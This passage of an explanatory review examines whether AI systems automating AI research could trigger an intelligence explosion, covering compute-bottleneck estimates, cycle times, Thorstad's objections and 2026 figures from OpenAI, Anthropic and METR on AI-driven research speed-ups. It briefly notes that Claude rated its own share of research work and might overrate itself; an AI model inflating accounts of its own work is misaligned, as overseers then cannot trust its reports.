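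They got opposite answers from the same 27 yearly observations. When they counted experimental compute in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, which corresponds to the last column of the table. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest model, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

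The answers differ because FLOP became cheaper while the largest models grew. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves and the largest training run becomes ten times bigger. An experiment of a fixed size now costs half as much, but an experiment at the scale of the largest model costs five times as much. Companies used far more compute per employee as FLOP became cheaper, which looks like they were substituting compute for employees. But if compute is measured in full-scale experiments, its price rose, and the same purchases look like companies paying more and more for something they couldn't replace.

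If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as in the simple model. If it is below 1, the supply of experiments caps effective research effort, so progress accelerates only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

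Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experimental compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always one-third as large as training compute. The number of full-scale experiments each company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure also looks low for OpenAI in 2024, given how little of its research compute went to final training runs. Many of the wages in their data were also estimates.

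Other reasons support the view that compute is a partial limit better than either estimate does. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed chips could run more experiments. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but not for experiments at the scale of the best model, because the developer can use the same efficiency gain to train a better model on the same chips. Testing a change at that scale then takes as many chips as before.

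Researchers could avoid the problem by drawing more conclusions from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If runs that small were always good enough, the same chips could support 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But this would be a one-time gain unless researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Some methods, including the transformer, also have a much smaller advantage at small scale.

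More labour could also make each experiment more useful. Automated researchers could check code for bugs before running it, choose tests more carefully and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. They could also shift to work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and tools. Forethought reports interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by only 40%. This is some evidence that compute does not tightly limit progress, but the researchers were imagining the same number of people with fewer chips. That changes the ratio of labour to compute much less than a thousandfold increase in labour would.

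History also counts against the strictest version of the limit. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, yet software progress has not stopped for lack of either labour or compute. This evidence is weaker if the input that matters is the number of full-scale experiments, which has changed much less.

A direct experiment would tell us more than further analysis of these old data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. Companies could at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be rough, but they would be about today's AI researchers and hardware.

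### The time each cycle takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain in efficiency immediately adds researchers. Ord argues that this makes an explosion look easier than it is, because a new model has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time.

Ord illustrates the importance of a minimum cycle time with an example from Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster machines let them finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no cycle can take less than three months, the speed is only 32 times the original after four years and 512 times after five. From then on it grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but steady.

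More generally, a finite number of cycles can't produce infinite growth, however large the improvement in each. For growth to become infinite by some date, the cycles have to get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit before then. This can happen if the cycle times are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, but not if they are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, whose sum grows without limit.

In the accelerating case in the first table, efficiency doubles about every 23 days once its growth rate is ten times higher. Large training runs can take three months or more, so efficiency would have to grow about 16-fold in the time it takes to train one model. Gains that reduce the compute needed to run an existing model could take effect at once, but those that require a new model would have to wait until it is trained.

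Forethought's main reply is that developers could shorten training as efficiency improves. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a developer could cut the training time to a third and still train with ten times the effective compute. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training or better tools, which takes less time than training a new one. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training runs get shorter as progress speeds up, and their main conclusions did not change.

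Ord doubts that the fastest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own tools, can continue for long while the underlying model stays the same. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over the work, settle into much faster but steady exponential growth once cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

This is a good argument against infinite growth, which few forecasters expect, but a weaker one against very fast progress. Ord points out that research running at a steady ten times today's speed would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

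He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from present measurements of r. Progress that is accelerating now can slow down later, and progress that is slowing can speed up again. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't prove or rule out an explosion unless one already knows which equation progress will follow.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that predictions of an intelligence explosion require rapid growth to continue for a long time, and that experience in other fields makes this implausible. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

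One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Chip density doubled about every two years between the early 1970s and the 2010s, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. In the growth model this shows that β is positive, which defenders of an explosion accept, but not that β is larger than λ. Research effort doubled just over four times in that period, while density doubled about 20 times, so r was around 5. Forethought reports estimates of 5 to 7 for hardware, though it warns that they may be too high. Denser chips did not automatically produce more human researchers, so chip research did not lead to an explosion.

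Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows slowly even when resources grow fast. In chess and Go, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in playing strength. Ord's discussion of measurement offers a reply, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Linear progress in rating points is therefore exponential progress in the odds, and neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. The feedback loop depends on how much a more capable model adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues found the hardest quantity to estimate.

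His remaining doubts concern bottlenecks and physical limits. Compute for experiments is a plausible bottleneck. Work that AI can't do is another, although Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which fast enough automation overcomes it. That result assumes that AI also speeds up hardware research, so it gives less support to an explosion on fixed chips.

Software must eventually reach a limit, because no program will make a pocket calculator as capable as an expert. Researchers disagree about how far away that limit is. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated AI researchers could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient to train. Part of this estimated gain comes from a comparison with the human brain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training such a system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the computation they estimate a brain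 does in a lifetime. If their estimate for the brain is right, a 10,000-fold improvement is possible, because people already learn that efficiently. The rest of the gain comes from guesses about how far a learning system could surpass the brain, and the evidence for those is much weaker.

Even these generous limits do not imply a long explosion. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. With their central values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after efficiency has improved about 70-fold, at which point progress starts to slow from a very high speed. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year of full automation, and about a 20% chance for ten years of progress. Thorstad's arguments are strong against growth that keeps accelerating until nothing is left to discover,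 but much weaker against three years of progress in one, which would need only a large initial jump and returns that do not collapse immediately.

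## How much AI research AI systems now do

The growth models describe what would happen once AI did all the research, and no company has reached that point. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on their progress, but the two companies measure different things.

| Company | What it counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
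| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Eight-hour days of agent running time per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | 5.7 (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that its model Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

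The task figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) and cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a third of their work and agents finished 46% of that third, agents would be doing about 15% of the total. The success rate can also rise without better agents, because researchers learn what to delegate. OpenAI warned of this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

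Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development, a figure that covers work whether or not anyone delegated it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the figure as a way for outsiders to follow what happens inside AI companies. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company arrived at it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is one step below full autonomy and means that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. No task reached full autonomy, and Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work.

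The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, so many trivial tasks can't dominate it. Chan and colleagues date the starting point to March and put it at 1%, which makes little difference to the trend. The bigger weakness is that Claude rated itself. If Anthropic used the same method throughout, a steady tendency to overrate itself would have raised the February figure too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though it could still make the 26% too high.

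### Why a share is not a speed-up

If coding takes half the time of a research project, even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Similarly, if the 26% of work that Anthropic says Claude leads took people no time, they would still have the other 74% to do, so the team would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

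AI may also produce work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code. Thomas Kwa of METR examined the case in which other work strictly limits progress. In that case, faster coding can increase even the amount of useful code only up to a point, although Kwa noted that some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. A commenter on the post said that in product development, easier coding lets teams test more ideas, but good ones turn up about as often as before.

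OpenAI made a similar point in September, in an earlier report called *Research acceleration*. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. Experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more compute, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. The best evidence of time saved comes from the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them, apparently because researchers now ask an agent.

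### What people report and what trials find

Companies often survey their staff about how much AI helps. In one such survey, Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. METR (2026) reviewed another, in Anthropic's February risk report, and thought it provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing may have influenced the answers. METR also had reason to doubt that people can judge such gains at all.

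In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

Those tools are now old, and nobody has run an equally good trial of newer ones. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment, and its raw results pointed towards a speed-up, but it called them very weak evidence. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't measure working time reliably when developers ran several agents at once. METR still thought it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025. Trials also get harder to run as the tools improve, because the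 people who benefit most have the most reason to refuse to work without them.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best agents. If six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, each is at least 1.7 times as productive. These answers are still opinions, but respondents had to weigh agents against something they value.

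Even an accurate productivity figure must be converted into a rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood's own estimate was that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, a true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

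METR has since tried to measure progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

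METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI by itself sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR would not have been surprised if the overall factor, including other changes, were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own judgement was similar but sounded more reassuring in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

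A speed-up of somewhat less than twofold therefore looks more credible than a fourfold one, but the evidence is hard to check. METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, because the index tests only those.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a new model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to do. AI has advanced much further in engineering. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up very little of what the company's agents wrote, and that people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

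Agents can do original work when someone gives them a clear target. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. When results are easy to measure, an agent can try many methods and keep whichever scores best. Agents are less dependable at working out what has gone wrong. GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that took experienced people hours or days to complete.

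Evidence about research judgement is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI was, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But researchers can check a prediction that a method will raise a score by running the method. It is harder to test whether a model can tell which projects are worth doing, because the experts who would mark its answers can be wrong and often disagree.

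The AI Scientist, an automated pipeline that Sakana AI, Jeff Clune and others described in *Nature* in March 2026, generated ideas for machine learning research, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. The team picked three of its papers and submitted them to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough to be accepted. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, which is reasonable because workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference and people chose which papers to submit.

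*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined where such pipelines depart from human researchers. It split each of 152 of the most highly rated papers from a 2026 conference into three tasks. An agent had to propose an idea from the papers the researchers had cited, plan experiments for the researchers' actual idea, and write a paper from their actual findings. A checklist measured how much of the original each attempt reproduced, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The agent scored 0.65 for writing, 0.36 for planning experiments and 0.29 for its best idea per paper.

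The agent often identified the same broad problem as the researchers but rarely the same method. Its best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem and 12% of those about the method. It also tended to combine pieces of the papers it had read. In a sample of 20, Si's team found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and none of the human ones.

A low-scoring idea may still be good, since an agent could propose something different and better. The main experiments also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that Si and colleagues chose because its training ended before the papers appeared. The study therefore suggests that agents do worse at the early stages of research than at writing, but it is weaker evidence about the best current systems.

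People also have to keep up with what AI produces. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave 12 researchers in three teams 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. All three teams complained that they couldn't absorb the output fast enough to evaluate it, and one stopped using AI to design its experiment. For 27 of the 33 uses of AI they logged, observers recorded no decision about whether to accept the result. An autonomous pipeline produced a complete draft on the same problem, but nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' work. No group worked without AI for comparison, and the deadline alone could explain much of the trouble.

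OpenAI's staff made similar complaints in interviews about poor judgement and "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce important insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

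Poor judgement matters less when experiments take little compute. Suppose experienced researchers choose ideas that work one time in ten, and agents one time in 50. The agents then have to run five times as many experiments for each success. That hardly matters if each test takes a few minutes on one chip, but if each takes a large training run, the company would do better to let people choose. Better research judgement would therefore reduce the number of chips needed for experiments.

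### Narrow gains and general ones

Most of the progress so far is in tasks whose results someone can check quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research has many such tasks because it takes place almost entirely on computers and has clear measures of success. This is a reason to expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, but a system that excels at it may not do as well in jobs whose results are harder to check.

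Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising a program against an AI research benchmark, from the broad ones that matter in the economy. A self-improvement loop might keep accelerating while its gains stayed mostly inside AI research. A company could then have models that rapidly improved their own training, but it would still need people to manage a project, negotiate a contract or decide what a customer wants.

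The self-improving route must eventually produce broad gains, because AGI has to be general, but narrow gains can help along the way. When AlphaEvolve and similar systems reduce the compute needed for training, researchers can use the compute they save on other ideas. But if AGI depends on something that nobody yet knows how to score, such as good judgement about open-ended problems, faster optimisation would only give people more chances to find it.

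The evidence is mixed on whether gains in one skill carry over to others. The general-purpose models that proved famous theorems in 2026 also write software, so progress has not been confined to a single skill. But results in both mathematics and programming are easy to check, and the models that Epoch AI tried on its own everyday work fell short of its standard for an employee.

Models are nearing the limits of existing tests, so better ones would help. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what it could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the skills behind AI research as increasingly hard to measure. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative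 extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by the middle of that year. These extrapolations rely on tasks that people can time and score, so they give little guidance on when an AI will be able to judge which projects are worth months of work.
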